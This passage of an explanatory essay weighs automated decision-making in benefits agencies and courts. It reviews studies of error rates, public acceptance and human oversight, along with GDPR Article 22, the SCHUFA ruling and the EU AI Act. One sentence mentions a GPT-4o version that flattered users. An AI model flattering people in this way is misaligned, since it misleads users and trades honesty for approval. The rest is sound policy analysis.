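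If a system really did halve the number of grave errors, the procedural objections would justify adding safeguards but not rejecting the system. But it is hard to show that a system makes fewer errors, even in courts, where researchers can check whether a released defendant returned or committed another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study that estimated at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm in the cases where those mistakes occur was a clear improvement, but replacing every decision had ambiguous results. Another study found that a widely used American risk score made more errors than judges did alone and was unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. The comparison would be even harder for a benefits agency, which rarely learns what happened to the people it refused.

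The comparison should also cover the whole process, including appeals. Suppose half of the 4,000 people whom officials wrongly refuse win an appeal, leaving 2,000 without help. If the agency adopts the more accurate system but abolishes appeals to save money, 2,000 people will still go without help. If it keeps an equally effective appeals process, only 1,000 will. Reducing the number of people wrongly left without help is therefore a reason to keep appeals as well as to adopt the system.

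### What people accept

In experiments published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels studied one possible reason by telling 700 people that a health insurer was considering using an algorithm for certain decisions about customers' plans. The more morally relevant participants thought those decisions were, the more inclined they were to switch insurers.

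People expected an algorithm to pursue the best outcome and a human to consider fairness and honesty in each case. They also disliked humans who decided only by weighing costs against benefits, but still preferred them to algorithms. So people seem to object partly to this way of deciding, and they might object less to a language model that could discuss fairness with them.

TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI* reports on a survey of more than 2,000 British adults. In the survey, 47 percent thought human staff should keep the final decision in areas such as benefits and mental health support, while 57 percent were comfortable with the government using information it already holds to fill in forms for them. Among regular AI users, 61 percent believed AI could improve public services, compared with 17 percent of people who didn't use it. The survey came from Pega, a company that sells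 software for automating such work, so an independent survey would be better evidence. Some people inside public services are also reluctant. One participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, opposed any use of AI for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims.

People's attitudes to a system are evidence of whether they will accept it, not of whether it deserves their trust. Many users liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them, and people could also reject a system that would treat them better. Acceptance still matters, because someone who distrusts a benefits system may never apply for benefits. For decisions with a clear moral impact, Dietvorst suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say, partly because people will find the result more acceptable. But if the human never changes anything, having one involved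 is a bad reason to accept the decision.

### Does a human in charge help?

Officials often have little chance to disagree with a computer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that they may lack the time, context or skills to decide a case properly, and may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined how a public register of algorithms describes Avola, a program that helps caseworkers apply the law. The register emphasises that caseworkers have the final say, which the study calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may assume that a program that simply implements the law must be right.

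The evidence from courts mostly suggests that judges do not rely too much on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that they do. In the first randomised field trial, judges who were given risk scores followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time.

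Judges don't always overrule a score for good reasons. In the Virginia study, when judges departed from the tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to relevant facts such as violent charges. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. These findings may not apply to benefits offices, because a judge usually hears from both sides, while a caseworker with a daily target may decide without hearing from anyone.

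Adding a person can also make a good prediction worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the score alone. Green has since argued that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

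Sometimes a reviewer does catch a serious mistake. A participant in *Fault Lines* described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got something completely different. She noticed because she read the summary. If she hadn't, the person she was assessing might have received the wrong care plan.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need to know that they are allowed to overrule the system, and their training should include cases where it is wrong. They need to see the system's confidence and limits when they make the decision, and their careers must not suffer because overruling it slows them down.

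People who review an AI system's recommendations also need enough time. A caseworker who receives 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, she can read only 21 of them. Her managers could test her review by adding 50 files with deliberately wrong recommendations and checking her answers before any take effect. If she corrects ten of them, she is catching one error in five.

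Even a careful reviewer will miss a hospital stay that isn't in the file. The claimant knows about it, so a phone call before the refusal would probably have helped this woman more than a second official's signature. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that discussions of oversight focus on the operator, although it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

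### What European law requires

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* describes two European Union laws as protecting the fairness of both automated decisions and the process behind them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the automation is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it.

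If an automated decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law can also authorise automated decisions, as it might for benefits. Article 22 requires that law to include suitable safeguards but doesn't specify them, so a claimant's protection could depend heavily on the country she lives in.

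In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give agencies. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency may therefore still be covered by Article 22 if a caseworker just clicks through a program's recommendations. It is less clear how much independent thought she would have to add for the article not to apply.

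Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. Authorities that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

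Even then, the AI Act may not help the woman in hospital. A program that only compares the date on a form with a deadline follows rules that people wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Which decisions are easier to delegate

The office could hand over some parts of the woman's claim to an AI system much more safely than others. Checking whether she was in hospital on the due date is one of the easier tasks, because a discharge letter settles it and everyone agrees what would count as a mistake. Judging whether she had a "good reason" for returning the form two weeks after she came home is harder, because careful officials might disagree.

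The office also needs a way to find the system's mistakes. An auditor can find wrongly granted extensions in the payment records, but wrongful refusals tend to go unnoticed. The office could check a random sample of refusals by contacting the people concerned. If it has refused 2,000 claims, and 12 refusals in a sample of 100 turn out to be wrong, it has probably made about 240 wrongful refusals in total.

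The harm from those mistakes depends on how easily the office can undo them. A mistaken extension costs some money. The office can reverse a mistaken refusal within a month, but by then the woman may have lost her flat. An appeal protects her only if payments continue while it is pending. If she is too ill to return a form, she may also be too ill to appeal, so staff would have to contact her.

These differences suggest letting the system approve claims but not refuse them. Suppose 1,000 forms arrive late and staff have 7,000 minutes to review them, or seven minutes each. If the system extends the deadline for 700 people with hospital or bereavement records, staff will have about 23 minutes for each of the other 300, long enough to read the file and perhaps make a phone call.

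This arrangement favours people whose troubles leave a record. A woman whose partner hides her post has no discharge letter. Her claim would be among the 300 that go to staff, who might come to see those claimants as people without an excuse. The arrangement also works only when the office can pay everyone who qualifies. When three families need one flat, approving one means refusing the other two, and the office can't easily take the flat back once a family has moved in.
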